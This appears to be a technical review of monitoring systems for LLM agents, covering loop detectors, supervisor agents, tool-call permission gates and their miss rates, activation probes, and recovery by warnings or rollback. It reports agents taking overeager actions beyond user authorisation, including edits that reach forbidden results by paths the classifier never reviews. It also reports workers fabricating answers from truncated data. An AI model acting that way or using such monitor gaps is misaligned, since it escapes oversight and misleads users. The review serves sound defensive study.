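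Sun and colleagues compared this pair with a critic, a prompted model that evaluates every step. The figures are average accuracy over four search benchmarks.

| Worker | Alone | Critic at every step | Fast and slow monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker-DeepResearch | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

The critic added 12% to 22% to the running time, while the pair added 3% to 7%.

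The trigger seems to have saved the time, and the past examples seem to have raised the accuracy. On 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, one of the benchmarks, the pair scored 53%, 23% and 23% with the three workers without its examples, and 62%, 26% and 29% with them. The critic scored 55%, 24% and 22%, almost the same as the pair without examples.

A monitor evidently doesn't have to be as good at the task as the worker it oversees. The slow monitor was Qwen3-30B, which was also the weakest of the three workers, yet it improved Tongyi-DeepResearch, which scored more than twice as high on the same benchmarks. However, GPT-5.2 wrote the examples, so some of a stronger model's ability may have reached the monitor through them.

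In a separate test, models had to find the faulty step in finished runs. On the automatically generated runs, Qwen3-8B with examples found it 34% of the time. GPT-5 found it 14% of the time without examples and 51% with them.

The fast check does need the worker's token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

### Whether the worker waits

Meta's Wink lets the worker continue while the observer reads, so the advice may arrive late. Gemini CLI makes the worker wait for a loop check to return before each new turn, as implemented in aishaneeshah's *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*. The first detection sends the worker a message describing the suspected loop, with instructions to confirm that it is making progress and to rethink its approach only if it isn't. A second detection ends the run, so a single false alarm uses up only one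 turn. Gemini CLI's configuration guide lists loop detection as on by default, and it can be turned off.

The worker has to wait for the monitor if the monitor changes what the worker sees. SupervisorAgent can replace a tool's result with a shorter or corrected version, so it has to finish before the worker reads that result. On GAIA, this raised the average time per task from 234 to 321 seconds, or 37%. Almost all of the delay came from shortening long results, since tasks took 236 seconds with that function switched off.

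In return, the system used 29.7% fewer tokens per task on average, down from about 528,000 to 371,000. The lower figure includes about 57,000 tokens used by SupervisorAgent itself. Accuracy stayed at 50.9%. Without the shortening function, the reduction was only 16.0%, so about half of the full reduction came from giving the agents less to read, which has little to do with noticing that a run has gone wrong.

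The functions that do respond to errors and inefficiency had less certain effects. When Lin and colleagues removed error correction, accuracy fell to 47.9%, a loss of five tasks out of 165. When they removed the guidance on inefficiency, it fell to 48.5%, a loss of four. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 36.7% on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and fell from 85.7% to 84.4% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

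In one GAIA task, the worker had to find a story by its date on the website of a company that makes dog harnesses, and it was paging through an 82-page blog. SupervisorAgent told it to stop and search for the date instead. At the next inefficiency check, SupervisorAgent let the worker continue. It later cut a sub-agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438 while keeping the answer. The run without SupervisorAgent failed, but the worker in that run had also searched a different company's website, so the advice about paging can't fully explain the difference.

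### The form of the verdict

The monitor has to return more than free text because other parts of the program must act on its verdict. AgentMonitor first infers the state of the run, including its current phase (such as installing software, launching the experiment or evaluating the result), and then chooses an action. If the worker keeps trying to install the same failing package, AgentMonitor might tell it to give up on the automatic set-up and build the environment by hand. Li and colleagues deliberately keep this guidance general and leave the details to the worker. AgentMonitor also enforces time limits and can end a run or return it to an earlier state.

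AutoSOTA improved on the published results of 105 papers, taking about five hours per paper. The reported experiments test the system as a whole, so AgentMonitor's contribution is unknown.

SupervisorAgent returns a structured object with three fields. For the invoice run, a good verdict in its format might be:

```
{
  "analysis": "The task is about March, but the call requests month 5.",
  "action": "provide_guidance",
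  "parameters": {
    "guidance": "Request month 3 before sending the email."
  }
}
```

The monitor's other options are to approve the step, replace the tool's result, or send a question to a separate agent for verification. Replacing the result is the riskiest, because the worker then treats any mistake the monitor makes as evidence. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor may omit or invent details when it compresses very long results. They also found that aggressive shortening can remove page structure and signs of truncation that the worker relies on.

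The actions available to SupervisorAgent depend on what triggered it. After an inefficiency alarm, it can approve the worker's behaviour, which matters because paging through a table may be the only way to read it. After an error, its instructions require it to intervene rather than approve. That seems too strict, because errors are often a normal part of debugging, although the program skips the check for some tool failures that the worker can handle alone.

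The prompted Companion returns three lines in at most 80 tokens: a status (on track, looping, drifting or stuck), a one-sentence reason, and guidance or "none". The probe returns only a probability. The program intervenes when that probability exceeds 0.55, but any advice has to come from another source.

### How far the Cognitive Companion's results go

The probe is the cheapest of these monitors to run, because it reuses numbers that the worker computes anyway. At layer 28 of the worker's 42 layers, it averages the activations over the last ten tokens, which gives a list φ of 2,560 numbers. It then computes

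P(degraded) = σ(w · φ + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Khan and Khan measured no added running time, compared with about 11% for the prompted version. A probe like this works only if the developer has access to the worker's activations.

There is only limited evidence that either version helps. The main experiment used one worker, Gemma 4 E4B, on six reasoning tasks without tools, with three runs per condition and six steps per run. Gemma also served as the prompted monitor and scored the quality of its own work. The results are effect sizes, meaning the difference between the average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

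| Task | Category | Prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Startup design | drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database choice | structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The prompted version's mean effect is +0.047, which is close to zero. The probe's is +0.471, but it would be about +0.16 without the liar paradox task.

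Khan and Khan conclude that the Companion helps most on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and may harm structured ones. But three of their six category averages don't match their task results. They report +0.37 for the prompted version on loop-prone tasks and −0.29 on structured ones, but the task results average about −0.06 and −0.03. They report 0.00 for the probe on structured tasks, where the task results average about +0.37. With these corrections, the prompted version does no better on loop-prone tasks than on structured ones, so there is little reason to turn it on only for certain types of task.

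The finding on repetition has a similar problem. In two early sessions on the liar paradox, the prompted version reduced the overlap in wording between consecutive steps by 52% to 62%. Over all six tasks, however, it did not reduce repetition on average (the mean effect was +0.014).

The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, from only 35 examples, 10 of them degraded. That score came from one of four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. The prompted Companion supplied the labels, so the AUROC measures how well the probe agrees with another monitor, not how well it detects real failures. When Khan and Khan collected new training data for the six-task experiment, only 3 of 32 examples were degraded, too few to compute a cross-validated AUROC. The training tasks also came from the same set as the test tasks.

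In several experiments, runs in which the Companion never intervened scored at least as well as the baseline. Khan and Khan call this a "presence effect" and list chance and biased self-scoring among the possible explanations. Either explanation would also cast doubt on the positive effects.

They also tried the prompted version with two very small workers, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on three tasks each. The monitor intervened about once per run, and measured quality did not change. Perhaps models this small can't use advice. But the quality score mostly measured the response's length and completeness, so it might not reflect better reasoning.

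### When a failure becomes catchable

No schedule or prompt can help if the run so far contains no sign of the failure. *CatchBench*, a benchmark by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), tests how much a detector can tell from different amounts of a run. In its early-warning test, detectors receive progressively more of a run and predict whether it will fail. The runs come from SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks, and tau-bench, in which agents use tools to handle customer requests.

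| Runs | AUROC during the run | AUROC after the run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (376 runs) | 0.534–0.818 | 0.319–0.850 |
| tau-bench (660 runs) | 0.541–0.645 | 0.490–0.665 |

Each range runs from the weakest detector to the strongest, and the scores during the run are averages over four points. On the software tasks, the best detector did nearly as well during the run as the best one did afterwards. On tau-bench, no detector reached 0.70, and even seeing the complete run barely helped. If a worker applies the wrong refund policy, a detector that has nothing to check the policy against may never notice, however many steps it sees.

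These scores are weaker evidence about monitors that read text, because the detectors described for this test mostly use counts of events and the links between steps. Even for these detectors, Zhao and colleagues found that run length could account for much of the apparent performance. On finished SWE-Gym runs, adding information about how steps depend on one another raised AUROC by 0.147 over a simple model of run size, but lowered it by 0.005 over a more flexible one. Tests of a monitor should therefore check whether it beats a plain step count.

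Loops may give more warning than other failures. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues report that a command-line worker's choice of actions starts to narrow tens to hundreds of turns before the worker starts looping. They measure this as a fall in action entropy, comparing a recent stretch of the run with runs that did not loop. A monitor that reads only the text could easily miss the change because the worker has not yet repeated anything.

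## Checking tool calls and the data they return

Before a tool call runs, a monitor can compare it with the task and judge what damage it could do. This is the only check that can stop a deletion or an email. After the call returns, the monitor can check whether the result is complete and plausible. This can reveal that half a table is missing, which the earlier check can't do because the call that fetched the table may have been correct.

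### Holding a call until a judge accepts it

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate for agents that look for security holes in computer systems with the owner's permission. The user's request sets the limits of the work, such as which machines the worker may touch. Each time the worker proposes a call, a judge model receives the call and a fixed general policy. Depending on the set-up, it may also receive the request and some of the run so far. If the judge accepts the call, the program runs it. Otherwise the program tells the worker to propose something else, or asks a person to decide.

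In one example, based on a real run, the worker had an analyst's help desk account and permission to read the tickets visible to that account. One ticket was hidden. The worker found an internal address for reassigning tickets and proposed a call that would make the analyst the hidden ticket's owner. The call was well-formed, so an argument check would have passed it, but the request forbade changing a ticket's owner.

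The test set contains 100 runs by five worker models, on tasks whose most direct solution crosses a limit. Five professional penetration testers labelled all 4,897 tool calls and, by majority vote, marked 7.7% of them as violations. Eight judge models then labelled the same calls, each with five different amounts of context. The table gives some of the results, with precision measured against the experts' labels.

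| Judge | Context besides the policy and the call | Violations caught | Precision | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | none | 0% | 0% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | request | 79% | 40% | $1.38 |
| GLM-5.2 | request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | $3.22 |
| GLM-5.2 | whole run | 86% | 53% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | request | 94% | 39% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | whole run | 84% | 46% | $17.64 |
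| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | request | 81% | 42% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | whole run | 44% | 58% | $8.07 |

Of the context given to the judges, the request mattered most. Seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations when they saw only the policy, but all eight caught between 60% and 94% when they also saw the request. Further context helped GLM-5.2, but several judges, including both Claude models in the table, caught fewer violations when they read the whole run.

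An average run had 49 calls, about four of them violations. GLM-5.2, given the request and the earlier calls, would miss about one violation every two runs, wrongly reject about three calls per run, and cost 16 cents. Opus 4.8, given only the request, would miss about one violation every four or five runs but wrongly reject five or six calls per run and cost 21 cents. Caldwell and colleagues recommend the GLM-5.2 setup for ordinary use and the Opus 4.8 setup where a single violation is unacceptable.

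Another comparison between the judges and the experts used F1, a single score that combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). The experts averaged 0.78 when each was scored against the majority of the other four. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, reached 0.66 when given the whole run. Opus 4.8 scored lower, at 0.60, and cost about three times as much.

These figures come from tasks designed to elicit violations from the worker. If only 1% of calls were violations and GLM-5.2 made errors at the same rates, about nine in ten of its rejections would be wrong. The judges labelled finished runs, so the test doesn't show whether a worker would complete its task after a rejection. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between judges are unreliable.

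### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a gate like this in its auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in this mode by default.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of tool calls. Calls that only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which at the time was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it reads the same input again and reasons before making a final decision.

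| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the worker tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many of these actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

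In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the worker might overwrite the project's history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorise it.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the worker's tool calls. Anthropic removes the worker's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the tool results, which could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the worker's framing influenced the decision. *ScopeJudge* reports a similar pattern, but framing can't fully explain it, because Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 43% when it received only the earlier calls, with no explanations or results.

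If the worker cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't determine whether the worker found the ID in a query or made it up. A classifier meant mainly to catch honest mistakes might therefore reasonably be given the results.

### Dangerous actions that never reach the gate

A gate can only stop the calls it reviews. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the worker to cancel "the stale jobs" when some of them belonged to other people. The worker, Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 unsafe ones, 115 went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%.

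File edits account for 51 of those 115. When the command for cancelling jobs or deleting stored files was unavailable, the worker often opened the file that listed them and removed the entries by hand. Edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, though the worker wasn't trying to evade review. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

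Ji and colleagues caution against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their requests place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The share of tasks that ended both complete and safe may be more useful to a developer, and it rose only from 29.7% without the gate to 32.8% with it.

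According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives some facts about the environment. These include whether the repository is public and, before a command that could discard work, whether there are unsaved changes.

The same article compares auto mode with human review. In a coding study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a typical user. Still, real users approve 97% of prompts, and the testers' refusal rate dropped from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

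OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little harm, and a separate agent reviews only the calls that need to leave it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and 7 were refused. The worker found a safer way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues say that more powerful models were better reviewers in their tests, but they give no figures, and the results for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 suggest that the pattern doesn't always hold.

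### Estimating need and risk from activations

A gate that checks only proposed calls can't catch a call the worker should have made but didn't. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to catch both missing and risky calls with two probes that read the worker's activations just before it acts. One estimates whether the step needs a tool, and the other estimates whether the next call's risk is low, medium or high.

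Both probes average the activations over the last 32 tokens, then pass them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A simple classifier takes these features as input. The features make an alarm easier to inspect because some have a recognisable meaning, such as passwords or numerical data. However, probes on the raw activations were more accurate on data like the training set.

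The tool-need probe was right on 75.3% of steps with GPT-OSS 20B as the worker and 71.4% with Gemma 3 27B, where guessing would give about 51%. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS skipped 343 calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about 258 of them. But in the main test, the probe also signalled a need for a tool on 225 of the 966 steps that needed none, so a monitor that paused the worker at every signal would interrupt many sound steps.

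The risk probe was right on 90.3% of GPT-OSS's calls, but rating every call low-risk would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 calls were low-risk. The probe did identify 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, all of which that constant guess would miss. It rated another 17 of them low-risk, so it would be a poor choice as the only check on payments or outgoing email. The risk labels were based on keywords and may not match a call's actual consequences.

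In the invoice run, the tool-need probe might have signalled the need for a tool call at steps 4 and 5, where the worker kept writing instead of repeating the query for March. The risk probe might have flagged the email at step 6, because Tatsat and Shater class outgoing messages as high-risk. Neither probe would have identified the wrong month. Tatsat and Shater tested how well the probes predict, but did not connect them to a running worker to see whether the warnings improve its results.

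### What workers do with faulty results

A correct tool call can still return bad data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studied this with 30 tasks that use real files, databases, a shell and a local web server. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. Each task has a known answer and an alternative route to it, so that a worker can recover when a tool fails.

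Four workers each attempted the tasks three times under every fault that applied, for 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known one and classified the run as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact), or an honest failure, which includes giving no answer.

| Worker | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
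| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

A reported failure usually does less harm than a fabricated answer, because the recipient knows to look elsewhere. By that standard, Haiku was much less reliable than DeepSeek, even though the two gave a similar number of correct answers.

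The faults also differed in what happened when the worker tried again:

| Fault | On a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | degraded again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
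| Login required | fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends in an error | fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how a run fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. That conclusion rests mostly on partial data, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. The rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower spread than the one between workers. The true rate for incomplete data is probably higher than 38.3%, because in about three in ten of those runs the fault never occurred or didn't change the result.

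The low success rate after "permission denied" is partly due to the test, which stopped workers from changing a file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's success on these runs rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. Outside a test, a pre-call gate might have to refuse a permission change, because the user may have locked the file on purpose.

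### Why truncated data misleads more than a refusal

When a tool refuses a request, it is clear that the data is missing, and the worker has to find another source, report failure or invent an answer. A truncated table looks like a normal, successful result, and the worker can compute an answer from it that looks complete. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for the mistake of accepting faulty data at first contact and building on it.

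The best evidence comes from a test that varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the point of failure the same. Workers fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. DeepSeek fabricated answers in 25% of runs after partial data and in none after a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 37% of runs after partial data and 33% after a refusal, so a weak worker may invent an answer whatever the tool returns.

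Kaynar and colleagues' evidence from retries is less convincing. Workers that repeated a failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. But the comparison counts only retries of calls that visibly failed, and partial data never looks like a failure, so the runs most prone to fabrication tend to fall into the low-retry group. When they looked only at outright refusals, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the worker retried.

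Written reasoning gives the worker a chance to detect that something is missing. When workers had to act without writing out their reasoning, they gave about as many correct answers, but their fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found a similar weakness with other kinds of bad data. The study tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios covering 12 types of fault. Every set-up did worst when a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, passing 13 to 29 of the 40 scenarios of this kind. In one, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with the year. Three of the five set-ups presented that figure as current.

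With automatic retries, Llama, the weakest agent, went from passing 3 of the 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10. But it never passed more than about 4 of the 10 stale-data scenarios, whichever remedy Mazumder and Lia tried. Each fault had only ten scenarios, and the researchers wrote most of the data-quality ones themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but the difference between the two kinds of fault is large.

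### Why a model-only judge failed

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor to catch fabricated answers. In an early version, a model read the run and judged the final answer. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong, 39 were correct, and the other 33 were presumably honest reports of failure. Fewer than four in ten rejections therefore caught a wrong answer, and the monitor sent the worker back from correct answers almost as often as from wrong ones.

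The judge could not independently determine the right answer. If the worker correctly added up a total itself, that total might not appear in any tool result, so it could look invented. A wrong total could also look well supported if it was based on truncated rows. The later version therefore replaces most of the model's judgment with programmatic checks.

### Supervision after an error, then four checks on the answer

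The final monitor has two parts. The first is a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which becomes active after the first error in a run. After each later step, it receives the task, the run so far, and counts of identical retries and consecutive errors. Its prompt lists common failures and suitable responses, such as retrying a timeout once or twice but looking for another source after a refusal. The supervisor can send the worker instructions up to five times per run.

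The second part checks the final answer:

1. Grounding: code picks out the main figures in the answer and looks for them in the tool results. If none of them appears, it rejects the answer.
2. Missing values: if the answer contains nothing to check, the program asks the worker to restate its result and checks again on the next turn.
3. Recomputation: if the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the worker retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
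4. Goal drift: a model checks only whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

Recomputation runs before the grounding check can reject anything, so that the monitor doesn't flag a correctly computed total as made up. Each rejection comes with instructions, and the worker can revise its answer once. A false alarm therefore does less harm, although it can still lead the worker to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

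The grounding check is less strict than Gurram's rule about unsupported numbers, because it rejects an answer only when none of the main figures has a source. An answer that mixes one sourced figure with an invented one could pass.

### A grounded answer that is still wrong

In one of the runs, a worker reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct total was $48,750. A truncated read had returned only half the rows. The following invented rows produce the same totals:

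| Row | Revenue | Returned to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | yes |
| 2 | $10,500 | yes |
| 3 | $9,000 | yes |
| 4 | $7,250 | no |
| 5 | $5,500 | no |
| 6 | $4,000 | no |

The supervisor never starts because the read succeeded without an error. Adding 12,500, 10,500 and 9,000 again gives 32,000, which matches the worker's answer, so the figure counts as grounded. There is also no missing value to ask about. The drift check passes because the user asked for total revenue and the worker gave a revenue total.

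The same checks would have caught a worker that added the three rows incorrectly or made up a figure of $50,000. They compare the answer only with the data the worker received, so they can't detect that the data is incomplete. Detecting that requires evidence from outside the worker's results, such as a separate query for the number of rows, which would have returned six instead of three.

The full results show how common this is. Out of 324 runs with the partial-data fault, the monitor never acted in 224.

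### How much the monitor helped

Kaynar and colleagues ran the same 2,100 faulted conditions with the full monitor, with a version they call "code-only", and with a short instruction telling the worker to report when data is unavailable and never invent a value.

| Outcome | No help | Honesty instruction | "Code-only" monitor | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 44.9% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
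| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.7% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 41.4% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

With the full monitor, there were about 225 more correct answers and 136 fewer fabrications. These gains may be slightly understated, because the recomputation step sometimes misinterpreted a task and rejected correct answers, for example when the task required a total converted into another unit. The six-point improvement on partial data is small enough to be due to chance.

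The name "code-only" is misleading because this version probably still included the supervisor, a model that reads the run after every error. Kaynar and colleagues define the version as the first three answer checks with the drift check disabled, and they never state that they switched off the supervisor. They also credit the full monitor's advantage to the drift check, which makes sense only if the supervisor ran in both versions. So the rise from 45.6% to 54.7% probably reflects the supervisor's help as well as the code.

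The monitor makes an average of 6.4 model calls per run, most of them by the supervisor, while the worker takes about 11 steps. A one-line instruction reduced fabrication nearly as much as the "code-only" monitor with almost no extra computation, so it may be enough if fabrication is the only concern. The monitor has a clearer advantage in helping workers reach a correct answer.

The monitor mainly helped the weaker workers. Correct answers rose from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 68% to 74% for DeepSeek. The monitor made Claude Haiku more cautious, reducing its fabrications by 6.9 points but also its correct answers by 5.7 points.

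Kaynar and colleagues describe the supervisor, Sonnet 4.6, as stronger than any of the four workers, and its prompt contained advice matched to the kinds of fault in the test. The gains could therefore come from a more capable model, better instructions or the checks on the answer. The study did not include runs with the supervisor alone or with a weaker model in its place, which would help to separate these explanations.

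## Choosing what happens after an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, the program running the worker can send a message, change the state of the run, or end the run. These responses differ in how much of the worker's progress they keep and how much information the monitor needs.

| Response | What the run keeps | Main cost | Failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that something looks wrong | everything | a short message | a visible slip that the worker can fix alone, such as a repeated call |
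| Directive on what to do next | everything | a message, plus the work of diagnosing the error | a mistake with a known remedy, such as a wrong argument |
| Replacement action, where the program runs a different call | everything except the replaced call | the worker builds on any mistake the monitor makes | one bad step with an obvious correction |
| Rollback to a checkpoint | files and conversation up to the checkpoint | storing checkpoints and repeating later steps | a wrong turn after useful work |
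| Fresh restart | the task, and sometimes old edits or notes | the work done so far | a false premise from the start |
| Stop | whatever the worker has produced | any success the run was about to reach | a hopeless run, or a finished one that keeps going |
| Call to a person | everything, while the run waits | time and attention | an irreversible action, or missing permission |

### One loop, three responses

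Suppose a worker has to fix a program that swaps the day and the month when it reads dates. The following run is invented.

| Steps | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| 1–7 | finds the faulty line in `dates.py` and corrects it |
| 8 | runs the tests, and one still fails because `export.py` contains a copy of the faulty line |
| 9 | assumes the settings are wrong and changes the date format in `settings.py` |
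| 10–20 | keeps editing `settings.py` and rerunning the tests, with the same failure each time |

The monitor raises an alarm at step 20. A good directive would tell the worker to undo its changes to `settings.py` and search for other copies of the faulty line. This takes one message and keeps the correct fix, but the monitor has to identify the real cause. A plain warning about the repeated failure requires no diagnosis, but the worker might respond by trying another date format.

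A rollback to the end of step 8 also keeps the correct fix, and it removes the bad edits and the reasoning that led to them. The monitor only needs to find the point where the run went wrong. However, the worker then has no record of trying `settings.py`, so it may try it again unless the program adds a note.

A restart needs no diagnosis, but it throws away the seven good steps along with the bad ones. It would be the better choice if the worker had misunderstood the bug at step 1.

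### Warnings and directives

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how much a worker needs to be told. They collected 129 errors that agents made while handling customer requests, calling functions and operating everyday apps. They then had 12 models continue from just after each error, with four levels of help. The most detailed was a repair plan, which described the error and, where the researchers had found a working fix, explained how to apply it.

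| Help given | Runs that corrected the error (of 1,437) | Runs that corrected it and met every other requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (2%) | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 33 (2%) | 2% |
| Location of the wrong action | 33 (2%) | 2% |
| Repair plan | 151 (11%) | 5% |

A warning barely helped workers correct errors, even when it pointed to the faulty step. Correction rates were low partly because nobody could fix some of the errors, but the pattern was the same for errors with a known fix. On the function-calling tasks, for example, workers corrected such errors in 10 of 228 runs without help and in 70 with a plan. The strongest worker, GPT-6.1-sol, did benefit from warnings. On customer requests, it corrected 24% of errors without help, 29% after a warning, 37% when told which step was faulty and 42% with a plan.

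Yang and colleagues found that a fixed reminder about a loop worked at least as well as advice from a second model. This probably differs from the result in *SecondChance* because the errors were different. A worker can find a loop in its own history once a message points it out, but most errors in *SecondChance* produced no sign of failure. For example, turning on roaming for the wrong phone line returns a success message. The repair plans in *SecondChance* also contained fixes that the researchers had already tested, whereas a live monitor has to find the fix itself.

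Replacing the worker's action is a stronger intervention than giving it a plan. When Dokme and colleagues supplied the exact corrective calls for 18 function-calling errors, corrections rose by another 14 points, but full recoveries rose by only 3, which could be chance. In a separate test, the program applied the correction itself, and workers undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs, so fixing the state evidently doesn't always fix the worker's plan. Developers can score a replacement by replaying the run with and without it, a method also used in the comparison of monitor sizes.

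Meta's Wink uses directives. For example, if a worker keeps reading an unchanged file, Wink sends it a message to reuse the copy in its history. Nanda and colleagues report that workers recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. They counted a worker as recovered if a judge model found clear progress and no repeat of the misbehaviour in the next 15 steps, whether or not the worker completed the task. Runs also tend to have only one intervention because the first message worked, and some workers would have recovered without any.

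Randomised comparisons found much smaller benefits than a 91% recovery rate suggests. Nanda and colleagues split live traffic in half for 15 days. With Wink on, the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. In a separate experiment, the observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it stayed silent and 15.1% when it sent corrections. These are still real benefits for a system that never delays the worker. When workers failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the instructions (37% of cases reviewed).

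Directives may also hurt a capable worker. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced SWE-PRM, a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 sends written corrections to a coding agent. The share of bugs fixed rose by 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and fell by 3.2 points for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. Neither change quite reaches statistical significance, so the harm is not established. Measuring it requires a trial that counts both the runs a message rescues and the runs it ruins, as the next section explains.

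### Rolling back without forgetting

A rollback can remove a bad edit and the misleading results that followed it, which a message to the worker can't do. But it also erases what the worker learned from the failure. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested a system that restores an earlier state and carries notes forward.

A reviewer examines the run at varying intervals or when the worker asks for help. If it decides to roll back, a selector finds the stretch of the run that contains the cause of the problem. To preserve as much good work as possible, it then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch that would remove the obstacle if restored. The notes that the worker keeps after a rollback contain facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reason for the failure. They leave out the worker's situation before the rollback,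 because that information is no longer true. For example, if the worker took a key from a drawer after the checkpoint, it no longer has the key, but it can still use the fact that the key is in the drawer.

On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 67.9% of tasks without a recovery system. Notes alone raised this to 70.5%, rollback alone raised it to 69.4%, and using both raised it to 76.8%. The same model served as worker, reviewer and selector, so the gain didn't come from a stronger monitor. The gain took about ten extra model calls per task.

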